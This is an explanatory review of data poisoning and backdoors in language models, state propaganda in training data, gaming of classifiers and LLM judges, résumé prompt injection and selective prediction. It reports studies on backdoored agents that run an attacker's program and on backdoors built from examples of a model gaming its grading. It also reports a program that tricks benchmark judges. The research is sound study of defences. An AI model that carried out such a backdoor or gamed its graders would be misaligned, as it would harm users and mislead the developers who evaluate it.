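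Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. Each model got about 20 tokens per weight, except that some of the smaller ones got half or double that. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 planted documents and trained every combination three times. The documents were meant to teach the model a harmless behavior, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average log loss per token and is high for text that makes no sense. A rise of 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

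With 100 documents, the backdoor failed. With 250, perplexity after the trigger rose by more than 200 at every model size, and the models wrote normally without the trigger. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor worked in both even though the share was about 20 times smaller for the largest model, which suggests that its success didn't depend on the share.

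The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data when the researchers used them to make a partly trained model switch from English to German. The same was true in fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, even when they raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

The rule may not apply to every attack. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes a fine-tuning attack in which 2,000 planted examples out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000, and concludes that the share of planted examples matters. That comparison alone doesn't rule out a fixed count, because 2,000 examples may already have been more than enough. But text planted to shift a general attitude has to compete with other text on the subject, as in the car example, so there is no reason to expect 250 documents to be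 enough for every purpose.

### What later training removes

Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. They didn't test whether a backdoor would survive post-training.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were planted. It then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a program of the attacker's choosing. When the trigger was something the user's own request would naturally contain, the largest model ran the program at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was something the attacker would have to place in material the agent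 reads, the largest model did so on only 10.5%.

The 92.7% success rate requires only one success in 32 attempts, which makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is. A success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce it. Even that rate would be a risk for a company whose agents handle thousands of requests a day. The poisoned models scored about the same as clean ones on ordinary tests (58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size), so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

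Graf and colleagues got a more reassuring result when they tried to shift a model's answers on one subject by planting text that favored one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. In a base model with 1.3 billion weights, planted text making up 0.1% of the tokens raised the preference for the favored company from 52.5% to 71.5% of comparisons. Clean instruction training lowered this to 54.0%, close to the 51.3% for a model that had never seen the planted text. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the shift after the same training.

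Later training removed more of the planted preference in larger models, but the planted backdoor was stronger in larger models. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies used different text, tests and later training. Neither tested a model with more than 4 billion weights. One possible reason they differ is that clean conversations give a model plenty of practice at answering ordinary questions, including comparisons, but none at responding properly to the trigger.

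### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where a poison had no effect until they added clean examples, even though one would expect clean examples to dilute the poison or, at worst, leave it unchanged.

In the main experiment, a language model told to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. An earlier study had shown that a model can pick up a trait from such lists if it started with the same weights as the model that wrote them. Yet a model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the model answered in German 72.0% of the time if the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Training for as long on the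 5,000 lists alone produced no German.

The likely reason is that the poisoned examples are ambiguous. The number task and the name Michael always occur together, so either could account for the trait, and training tends to attribute it to the task. The trait then doesn't show up in ordinary conversation, which doesn't involve number lists. Clean lists show that the task alone doesn't go with the trait, which leaves the name. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model, in which the share of the trait that appears in response to the trigger is

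$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one. The constants *a* and *c* measure how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the paper's illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises this to 76%, while adding unrelated ones (*q* = 0) leaves it at 3%.

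The effect also appeared in a small classifier of handwritten digits and, more worryingly, with examples of a model gaming its grading criteria. A model fine-tuned only on those examples gave harmful or hostile answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions when the trigger was present. The rate was 15.7% when clean examples made up four fifths of the data.

Apart from the digit classifier, these results all come from fine-tuning two small language models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, on data the researchers built for the purpose. They didn't test pretraining or larger models. The formula also doesn't explain why one of the models learned the German backdoor without any clean data once it had 50,000 poisoned examples. Still, the experiments show that a developer can't always establish that a batch of data is safe by training a model on that batch alone.

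### Propaganda written for models

The Pravda network consists of well over a hundred websites that republish material from Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots more than at people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

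Audits disagree widely about whether this works. In March 2025, the company NewsGuard found that chatbots often repeated the Pravda network's stories. Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives* gives the figures. A month later, the academic audit *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found little repetition. In July 2026, the think tank Demos examined claims from a sanctioned Russian foundation, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). The two latest audits are GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) and the largest of all, described in Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026).

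| Audit | What it asked | Answers that repeated the claims |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false stories, ten chatbots | 34% |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 13 prompts, four chatbots, 416 answers | 5% |
| Demos | Five models, 3,000 answers | About 17% |
| GDI | Topics with little mainstream coverage, two models, 128 answers each | 70% and 71% |
| Greene and Shapiro | 6,000 questions, five models, nearly 90,000 answers | Under 10% |

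Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of questions. GDI deliberately picked subjects that reputable outlets had hardly covered, known as data voids. In the academic audit, almost all of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites were replies to narrow questions that closely matched Pravda stories. Greene and Shapiro found that repetition was even rarer for ordinary questions about Ukraine. The academic audit also criticizes NewsGuard for not publishing its full list of prompts and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. The low figures are therefore the better guide to ordinary use, while the high ones show what can happen when somebody asks about an obscure claim.

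None of these figures shows that propaganda got into a model's weights. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a false story may come from a page found seconds earlier. Despite its headline, Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) quotes NewsGuard describing the network as infiltrating "retrieved data". The distinction matters because a company can block a website from its search tool in a day, but can't easily remove its influence from a trained model.

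*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, reports that Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. Each monthly release of the archive contains roughly 2 billion items. The lab also gave a large open model, Llama 3.1 405B, the first sentences of known articles to see whether it would continue them. The model reproduced one article by the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word, but nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Its training data ended in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test couldn't show whether any model has absorbed them.

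DFRLab nevertheless concludes that training data "has already been compromised", and cites the 250-document result as a reason for alarm. This conclusion goes further than the evidence, because developers filter the archive before using it. Souly and colleagues also trained models only to produce gibberish after a trigger, which is a different task from changing a model's output about a war that thousands of newspapers cover.

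China provides better evidence that state media can affect a model through training. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in one open training dataset shared long passages with articles that the state had scripted or selected. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%. Commercial models could complete distinctive phrases from these articles, so the articles were probably in their training data. The researchers also further trained a 13-billion-weight open model on 6,400 scripted articles. When asked in Chinese about China's government, it then gave a more favorable answer than the original model almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese text had a similar but smaller effect. The original model had been trained on little Chinese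 text, so the effect could be smaller on a model trained on more.

Waight and colleagues think this influence has so far been unintentional, since the articles were written for human readers. It isn't limited to China. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes a test of GPT-5.5 on 38 countries, each home to most speakers of its language. The less free a country's press, the more often the model described those in power more favorably in that country's language than in English. This is only a correlation. Small languages are an obvious weak point because they have fewer independent pages to offset the official ones. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state media supply up to 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

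### Defenses

To help developers check their data, Carlini and colleagues proposed that each dataset include a hash of every file, which is a short code that changes if the file does. Six of the ten datasets they studied adopted this. A matching hash shows that a picture hasn't changed since it was listed, but not that the original was harmless, and the check also rejects pictures that have only been resized. For copies of Wikipedia, the researchers suggested waiting before including an edit, so that moderators have time to undo it.

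Filtering by source works against known sites. The developers of TildeOpen removed the Pravda network and other domains under EU sanctions from their training data. But only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state text came from a known government or news site, so a list of banned domains would have missed most of them. Some developers rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed crude planted strings but left about two thirds of the planted claims recognizable.

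Later training on clean data sometimes helps, as the studies above found, but a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily confirm that it has removed a backdoor.

It is unclear how these findings apply to the largest models. The constant-number result was tested only on models with up to 13 billion weights, and the leading developers don't publish what they train on. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested models with up to 72 billion and found larger ones more susceptible, but it studied fine-tuning, where the attacker's examples are mixed with a much smaller amount of clean text. If the number of documents needed does stay constant, a bigger dataset makes the attack easier, because it draws on more places where somebody could plant the documents.

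## How do people take advantage of a model's known preferences?

People can get a favorable answer from a model by exploiting a bias it already has, without planting one in its training data. Applicants, borrowers and sellers can give a model what they know or guess it rewards, like the pupil who padded an essay to get a higher mark.

### A cut-off and a cost

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a two-player game. Its example starts from a finding that children do better at school if their parents own more books. A school could use the number of books to choose among applicants, but parents who found out could buy books that nobody reads.

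In the game, a player called Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people based on their features. Another player, Contestant, sees the rule and can change those features at a cost before Jury applies it. Contestant receives 1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, so a change is worthwhile only if it costs less than 2. Jury wants its decision based on the changed features to be the correct one for the original features.

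Suppose that the children who will do well are those from homes with at least 100 books, and that each extra book costs a family 0.05. A family will buy up to 39 books to get its child in, because 40 would cost 2, which is all that admission is worth to it. If the school sets its cut-off at 100, every family with at least 61 books gets in. If it sets the cut-off at 139, families with 100 books buy 39 more, but families with 99 don't buy any because they would need 40, so the school accepts exactly the children it wanted.

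The higher cut-off restores accuracy, but a family with 100 books now has to buy 39 useless ones. It also works only if every family faces the same cost. A richer family that finds books half as costly will buy up to 79, so it can get in if it starts with 60. A poorer family that finds them twice as costly will buy at most 19, so it needs to start with 120. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) cites earlier work showing that rules built to resist manipulation can burden some groups more than others.

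Hardt and colleagues found a fast way to compute a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change has the form

$$c(x, y) = \max\{0,\; c_2(y) - c_1(x)\}$$

where *x* is where the person starts and *y* is where they end up. The books fit this form. For costs in general, they proved that no fast algorithm can come close to the best rule in every case unless P = NP. On spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when they assumed only a little gaming.

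### Gaming and improvement

Some changes improve a person's actual prospects. A family that reads its new books may raise a better pupil, and an exam can lead students to learn the subject. The game leaves out such cases because it assumes that every change is like buying books nobody reads, which does not affect a child's prospects.

The difference between gaming a model and really improving matters for accuracy as well as fairness. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) models people who really improve. Their changes cause only covariate shift, which an accurate model can withstand. Gaming causes concept shift, because having 100 books at home no longer predicts what it used to.

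A decision maker would therefore like to reward only improvement. *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior* shows when that is possible, and that if any reasonable rule can do it, a simple weighted sum can. The decision maker could also use only features that cause the outcome, but causes are hard to establish, and many useful predictors aren't causes.

### A field experiment in Kenya

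People game rules like these. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) mentions a census that added a question about flat-screen televisions. People who wanted to look poorer then underreported owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey. A later version of the study, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), recounts a case that Bloomberg reported in 2015. A lender scored customers by how they used their phones, and a fraudster studied its decisions for months with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

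In a three-part experiment, Björkegren and colleagues tested whether a model could account for gaming in advance. They recruited 1,557 adults in Nairobi to install an app that recorded how they used their phones. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to what it predicted about them.

1. In some weeks, the app only watched.
2. In others, it paid for one behavior, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This showed how easily people could change each behavior.
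3. In the last part, it offered up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that the user was, for instance, a high earner. Some participants saw the exact formula and others didn't.

In a simple model of gaming, a rule pays a person β for each unit of a behavior, and changing the behavior by *d* units costs the person *cd*²/2. The person gains most by changing it by *d* = β/*c* units. The estimated *c* was 0.035 for sending a text and 0.48 for making a call, so a reward of one cent per text should produce about 29 extra texts, and one cent per call about two extra calls.

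If everybody shifted by the same amount, the designer could subtract it. But people differ. Those at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behavior as those at the 10th, so a rule that relies on texts partly measures skill at gaming. The "strategy-robust" method picks the weights that will work best after people have responded:

$$\min_{\alpha,\beta}\; E\left[\Bigl(y - \alpha - \beta\bigl(x + \tfrac{\beta}{c_i}\bigr)\Bigr)^2\right]$$

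Here *y* is the designer's desired payment, *x* is the person's natural behavior, and $c_i$ is that person's cost. The ordinary rule for predicting income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, while the robust rule deducted only 0.107 cents.

The table gives the typical gap between what people received and what they should have received, across all the characteristics the app tried to predict.

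| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the ordinary rule raised the error by 23%. When they saw the robust rule instead, the error was only 9.3% higher than with the ordinary rule hidden. The 51-cent difference between the two disclosed rules is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.021), but the 19-cent difference for income alone could easily be. The robust rule is slightly less accurate when nobody games it.

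The experiment compared two weak predictors, since each formula used at most three behaviors and phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income. The hidden formulas also performed well partly because participants guessed badly. In 61% of the comparisons, their average behavior moved in the direction that the formula penalized. Participants had only a few weeks to guess, which is a mild test of secrecy, as the man with the SIM cards showed.

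Companies more often deal with gaming by retraining on new data. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with settings chosen to make gaming very damaging. The ordinary rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining lowered the error to 1,491, but the next round raised it to 4,215, and it kept alternating. Each new rule ignored the behavior that people had just been gaming, so they stopped gaming it, and that behavior looked useful again. The robust rule's error was 6.9. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, retraining did nearly as well as the robust method after about four rounds, then got worse.

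### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others because human judges are slow and expensive. In 2023, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time. They also measured three biases in the models then used as judges.

"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" tested whether language models used as judges are biased by an answer's position, length or style. Each model saw pairs of similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for 65% of pairs, chose whichever answer came first for 30%, and chose whichever came second for 5%. Anthropic's first Claude model chose whichever came first for 75%. To test for length bias, 23 answers were padded by rewording points already made. GPT-3.5 and Claude rated the padded version higher in 91% of cases, and GPT-4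 did so in 9%. GPT-4 also gave its own answers a win rate about 10 points higher than people did, and Claude about 25 points higher. This may reflect a preference for their own style, but the data were too limited to confirm it. These models are long obsolete, so the figures don't show how large the biases are in current ones.

The usual way to correct for position bias is to ask the model twice, swapping the order, and call the result a tie if the verdicts differ. With GPT-4, this would have left 35% of the pairs undecided, though these were hard pairs whose answers were close in quality. Randomizing the order and asking once takes half as many queries. This balances the averages over many comparisons, but an individual candidate still gains or loses because of their position.

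A judge's preference for longer answers needs a different correction. AlpacaEval is a benchmark on which a judge compares a model's answers with a fixed set of reference answers. Yann Dubois and colleagues reported in 2024 that one GPT-4 model won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be brief and 64.3% when told to be wordy. They fitted a formula that predicts the judge's verdicts partly from the difference in length between the two answers, then recalculated the win rate with the length term set to zero. The range narrowed to 41.9%–51.6%, so a model could still gain nearly ten percentage points by writing more. The correction also doesn't distinguish padding from useful detail, so it may remove credit for both.

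*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) then got a win rate of 86.5% on the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval with a program that gave the same irrelevant reply to every question. The program also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, two similar benchmarks. The researchers had designed the reply to confuse the judge rather than match its preferences, so correcting for length did not prevent the high score.

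Arena-Hard-Auto has since released a second version, in 2025, with new questions and newer judges. It has also added a correction for formatting, such as headings and lists, but corrections for style don't deal with this kind of attack. A check for identical replies would catch the program, but the paper warns that a cheat could use a language model to write less obvious replies. The paper calls its experiments mainly a proof of concept, and they don't show that any developer has cheated this way, though developers have a motive because a high win rate is good publicity.

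### Résumés that suit the reader

A model's preference for its own style matters more when the model screens job applicants. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. Nine models each wrote a new opening summary from the rest of the résumé. Each model then picked the stronger of two summaries, its own and the person's. The researchers randomized the order of the two and asked the models to write 32 to 84 words, the range of lengths for the middle half of the human summaries.

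The bias is the chance that a model picks its own summary minus the chance that it picks the person's. After adjusting statistically for length, tone and other signs of quality, the five largest models had biases of 67% to 82%. GPT-4o's 82% means it would pick its own summary 91% of the time and the person's 9%. The smallest model, with 1 billion weights, was the only one that didn't clearly favor its own.

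Xu and colleagues had people compare some of the pairs to check whether the models simply write better summaries in a way the adjustment missed. The three models they checked tended to choose their own summaries even where people preferred the human one. This is useful evidence, though only three people judged each type of comparison, on 30 pairs each.

"Self-preference" may be too narrow a name. GPT-4o favored DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own by 39 points, while DeepSeek-V3 favored its own over GPT-4o's by only 12 points after adjustment. Much of the bias against human writing therefore seems to be a preference for how language models write in general. If so, an applicant can benefit without knowing which model the employer uses. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) also reports a preference that doesn't depend on the candidate's quality.

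To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues had ten résumés compete for four interviews in each of 24 occupations. Five were written by humans, and five were versions with summaries written by the model that judged them. The versions with the model's summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to get an interview, with the largest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting.

They also tried two corrections. In one, they told the judge not to consider whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the other, they added two small models and took a majority vote.

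| Bias toward own summary | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Instruction to ignore the source | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| Panel of three models | 30% | 23% | 29% |

The panel looks much better, but part of the improvement may come from noise in the small models' votes. If the two small models voted at random, they would outvote GPT-4o a quarter of the time. GPT-4o's own summary would then win 0.91 × 0.75 + 0.09 × 0.25 = 70.5% of comparisons, and the bias would fall from 82% to 41%. Random votes would also halve any other preference, including a preference for better résumés, so an employer who uses a mixed panel should check that it still favors better applicants. A panel of large models would be a better judge, but voting won't remove a preference for AI writing that they share.

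Commercial products seem to have similar faults. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026, describes tests of two recruitment platforms. Generic AI-written CVs scored higher than human-written ones even though they left out obvious information, and the same CV got different scores on different attempts.

Cruder tricks work on some models and not on others. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added finance terms to the résumé of somebody with no relevant experience. The rating rose from 15 to 92 out of 100 with a version of Grok and from 10 to 89.5 with a version of Le Chat, but didn't rise with the versions of ChatGPT and Gemini tested. ChatGPT described the résumé as satirical or incoherent. An applicant who doesn't know which model will rate the résumé can't know whether the trick will work.

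These tests show that the biases exist, but they don't show that applicants exploit them. Many applicants write with a language model, but they may only want to save time or improve their English. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which help with writing increased hiring, so it has uses besides exploiting an AI screener's bias.

There is better evidence that some applicants deliberately try to manipulate screening models by hiding instructions to them in résumés. *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) looked for such instructions in real résumés and found them in 1% of 200,000, or about 2,000, according to Nordqvist (2026) in *1% of resumes contain hidden prompts to trick AI hiring tools*. Giving a model instructions is different from writing in a style it favors, and the count doesn't show how many of these applicants got an interview because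 of the hidden text.

### Shopping agents

A shopping agent is a language model that chooses or buys products for somebody. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) tested several on a mock shopping page with eight products. It used 500 versions of the page for each type of product, shuffling the positions, randomly assigning labels such as "Sponsored", "Overall Pick" and "Only 3 Remaining", and randomly changing prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. Because products received these advantages at random, any consistent difference in sales must come from the advantages and not from the products.

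A product's position on the page affected AI shopping agents' choices, though different models favored different positions. The agents tended to avoid sponsored products and favor those the platform endorsed. In another test, a seller's AI agent made small changes to a product description to suit AI buyers, which sometimes gave the product a much larger share of sales.

The order in which offers arrive can matter even more. In 2025 Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which customers' agents dealt with businesses' agents. The customers' agents often accepted the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a better product. A business could exploit this by replying quickly, without knowing how the model works.

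A shopper's agent could shuffle the list before choosing and wait for several offers before comparing them. These steps would spread the benefit of a good position more evenly, but the agent might still buy the wrong product on a given occasion. They also wouldn't help with endorsements. A platform's pick may be a good product, in which case an agent should give it some weight, but the platform may also have other reasons for picking it.

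Both markets were simulations, so they don't show what real sellers do. Some companies won't need to exploit an agent's preferences, because they run the agent. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments with 2,012 people in which an assistant promoted randomly chosen e-books in conversation. People selected those books substantially more often than when the books were sponsored listings in ordinary search results.

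Sellers have adapted to older models for years. Björkegren and colleagues note that companies spend many millions of dollars a year adjusting their websites to rank higher in search engines. If enough customers start using shopping agents, these companies will have a reason to adjust their product pages to suit the agents.

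## Can a model protect users by declining to answer?

Developers can let a model decline the cases it is most likely to get wrong, since they can't remove every error that a seller or an attacker might exploit. A lender's model might pass doubtful applications to a loan officer, and a chatbot might reply "I don't know". Researchers call this selective prediction. It helps only if the model is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right.

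### Ranking answers by confidence

The developer picks a threshold and lets the model answer only when its confidence is at or above it. A higher threshold lowers the answer rate, the share of cases the model answers. Suppose a model gives ten answers with confidences of 99, 97, 95, 91, 88, 82, 74, 66, 60 and 55%, and the answers at 91, 66 and 55% are wrong.

| Threshold | Answer rate | Wrong answers | Error rate |
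|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| 60% | 90% | 2 of 9 | 22% |
| 70% | 70% | 1 of 7 | 14% |
| 90% | 40% | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| 95% | 30% | 0 of 3 | 0% |

Plotting the error rate against the answer rate shows the trade-off at each threshold. The error rate usually falls as the model answers less, but here it rises again at 90% because of one confident mistake. Averaged over all ten possible answer rates, the error rate is 15%. It would be 6.5% if the three wrong answers were ranked at the bottom, and 30% if the ranking were random. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) shows such a curve for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10. The classifier is right about 95% of the time on all the photographs, and 99.5% of the time on the 80% it is most confident about.

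The value of abstention depends on the model's discrimination, not its calibration, because the curve depends only on the order of the confidences. Halving every confidence would ruin the calibration but leave the curve unchanged. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the first model is perfectly calibrated but gives every answer 90% confidence, so abstention doesn't help, since any threshold lets through either all of its answers or none. The second model, with about 98% confidence on common cases and 20% on rare ones, would answer only the 900 common cases at a threshold of 50%, and its error rate would fall from 10% to 2.2%.

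Recent language models differ just as much in how well their confidence predicts their accuracy. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) compared each model's accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on the 30% it was most confident about. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy rose from 92.7% to 98.7%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hardly changed, because it was highly confident about nearly everything. DeepSeek-R1's fell from 85.3% to 55.1%, so about nine tenths of its errors were in that 30%.

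Abstention also withholds many correct answers when a model is already accurate. To reach 98.7% accuracy, Sonnet 4.6 would have to withhold 70% of its answers, and about 90% of those would have been right.

### Groups that gain less

The second model in the 1,000-case example answers none of the rare cases. If those cases all come from one group of people, that group gets no answers from the model. A group can also be worse off when the model does answer. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested models on five datasets in which a misleading clue usually goes with the right answer. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models answered fewer cases. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, answering only half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next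 worst. When the task was to name the hair color of celebrities in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell.

A model trained on chest X-rays can learn to detect fluid around the lung by looking for a chest tube, because doctors commonly treat the fluid with one. It may then be confidently wrong about patients who have fluid but no tube, and their illness may have gone untreated. Having the model decline to answer when its confidence is low won't remove these errors.

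Jones and colleagues analyzed this by giving each answer to a yes-or-no question a signed score. The score is the model's confidence if the answer is right and minus the confidence if it is wrong, with confidence scaled so that a fifty-fifty guess scores zero. Abstention removes the answers with scores near zero. The table shows three invented groups before and after abstention with a threshold of 1. Each group's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

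| Group's average score | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy, answered cases | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

For distributions of this kind, Jones and colleagues proved that raising the threshold always helps a group whose accuracy starts above 50% and always hurts one that starts below. The best-served group in the table gains the most and gets the most answers. The worst-served group fared even worse with real models than with a rule that kept the same numbers of right and wrong answers but chose them without regard to group. Abstention helped every group when the researchers trained models to be about equally accurate for all of them, but that training requires knowing who belongs to which group.

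Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026), in *The Margin Knows the Background*, tested whether a different measure of confidence would spread abstention more evenly. They used three models that match photographs to text descriptions, and pictures of birds on land or water backgrounds. They measured confidence as the gap between a model's two highest scores, and set a threshold meant to have the model answer for 80% of pictures. The answer rate for the least-answered group was 13 to 22 percentage points below the overall rate. Swapping the background behind a bird changed the confidence, so the measure partly reflected whether the bird matched its surroundings.

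Using the highest score alone reduced the shortfall to between 4 and 6 points but raised error by 1.5 to 2.3 points. On a second dataset, of 60 kinds of object in six settings, the same switch raised error by about 4 points. It narrowed the shortfall by 2.6 and 4.3 points for two models. It did not narrow it for the third, where adding random noise to the original measure worked at least as well. Noise is a useful comparison because a purely random confidence measure would treat all groups equally but be worthless. Sahoo and colleagues proved that groups get equal answer rates at every threshold only if confidence is statistically independent of group. A measure may meet this condition on one dataset but not on another.

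Language can also affect how often a model answers. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) cites a finding by Yao and colleagues that, with a single threshold, models answer requests in English more often than in other languages. Models still answered English requests more often when each language had its own threshold, set to produce the same error rate. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) reports that translating the inputs narrows such gaps.

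In *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), models that predict pupils' answers abstained on about 20% of cases. The abstention rate was similar across gender categories, at 19–22%, but rose with age, from 15–18% in the younger school years to 22–29% in the older ones.

### Handing cases to people

When a model passes its doubtful cases to a person, the accuracy of the two together is

$$\text{accuracy} = r\,a + (1-r)\,h$$

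where *r* is the answer rate, *a* is the model's accuracy on the cases it answers and *h* is the person's accuracy on the rest. A skin-cancer classifier described in *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* was right on 89.7% of all cases, and on 95.1% of those it kept after deferring the most uncertain fifth. It would therefore have been right on about 68% of the deferred cases, so the handover improves accuracy only if doctors do better than that on them. A doctor's overall record doesn't settle this, because the deferred cases may be hard for doctors too.

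A model that declines to answer can leave experts with a heavy workload. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a model for images of the digestive tract was right on 68.3% of cases after a change in image resolution. Its accuracy reached 85.2% when it answered only a quarter of the cases and left the rest to experts. The improvement came mostly from recognizing healthy tissue, and the model still caught only 61% of the abnormalities in the quarter it answered.

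Models also tend to defer particular kinds of cases. In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, a study of programs that outline liver tumors on scans, deferring 30% of cases removed mainly small tumors. In 22 of the 35 deferred cases, the program had outlined nothing. Deferring only blank outputs worked just as well as using the confidence score until the share of cases answered fell below about 80%.

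A lopsided selection of cases can affect the judgment of the people who receive it. In an experiment described in *Too Much of the Same* (2026), 226 people judged cases that a model had supposedly deferred. Those who received far too many cases of one class were less accurate than those who received a more balanced set. This result is evidence against the usual assumption among designers of these systems that *h* stays the same whatever the model defers.

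A company could instead show the reviewer every prediction and flag the uncertain ones. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) compare this with withholding uncertain predictions in UK decisions about credit and reoffending. When uncertain predictions are withheld, some applicants get a quick decision assisted by the model, while others wait longer and depend on which loan officer they get. If the model is more often uncertain about one ethnic group because it has less data on them, a neutral threshold can put that group at a disadvantage and may break the Equality Act 2010. Sargeant and colleagues think flagging is legally safer because the reviewer still has the prediction, though it also carries some risk.

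There is reason to doubt that flagging predictions leads to better decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with suggestions from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. A reviewer might likewise accept a flagged prediction, whereas withholding the prediction would leave them to decide unaided. Whether flagging or withholding works better depends on how good the reviewer is at the deferred cases, which few deployments are likely to have measured.

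### Attacks on the confidence signal

If a model declines to answer when its confidence falls below a threshold, an attacker can target its confidence as well as its answers. Galil and El-Yaniv made small changes to photographs that lowered a classifier's confidence when it was right and raised it when it was wrong. The changes didn't alter the classifier's answers, so a company that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the attack.

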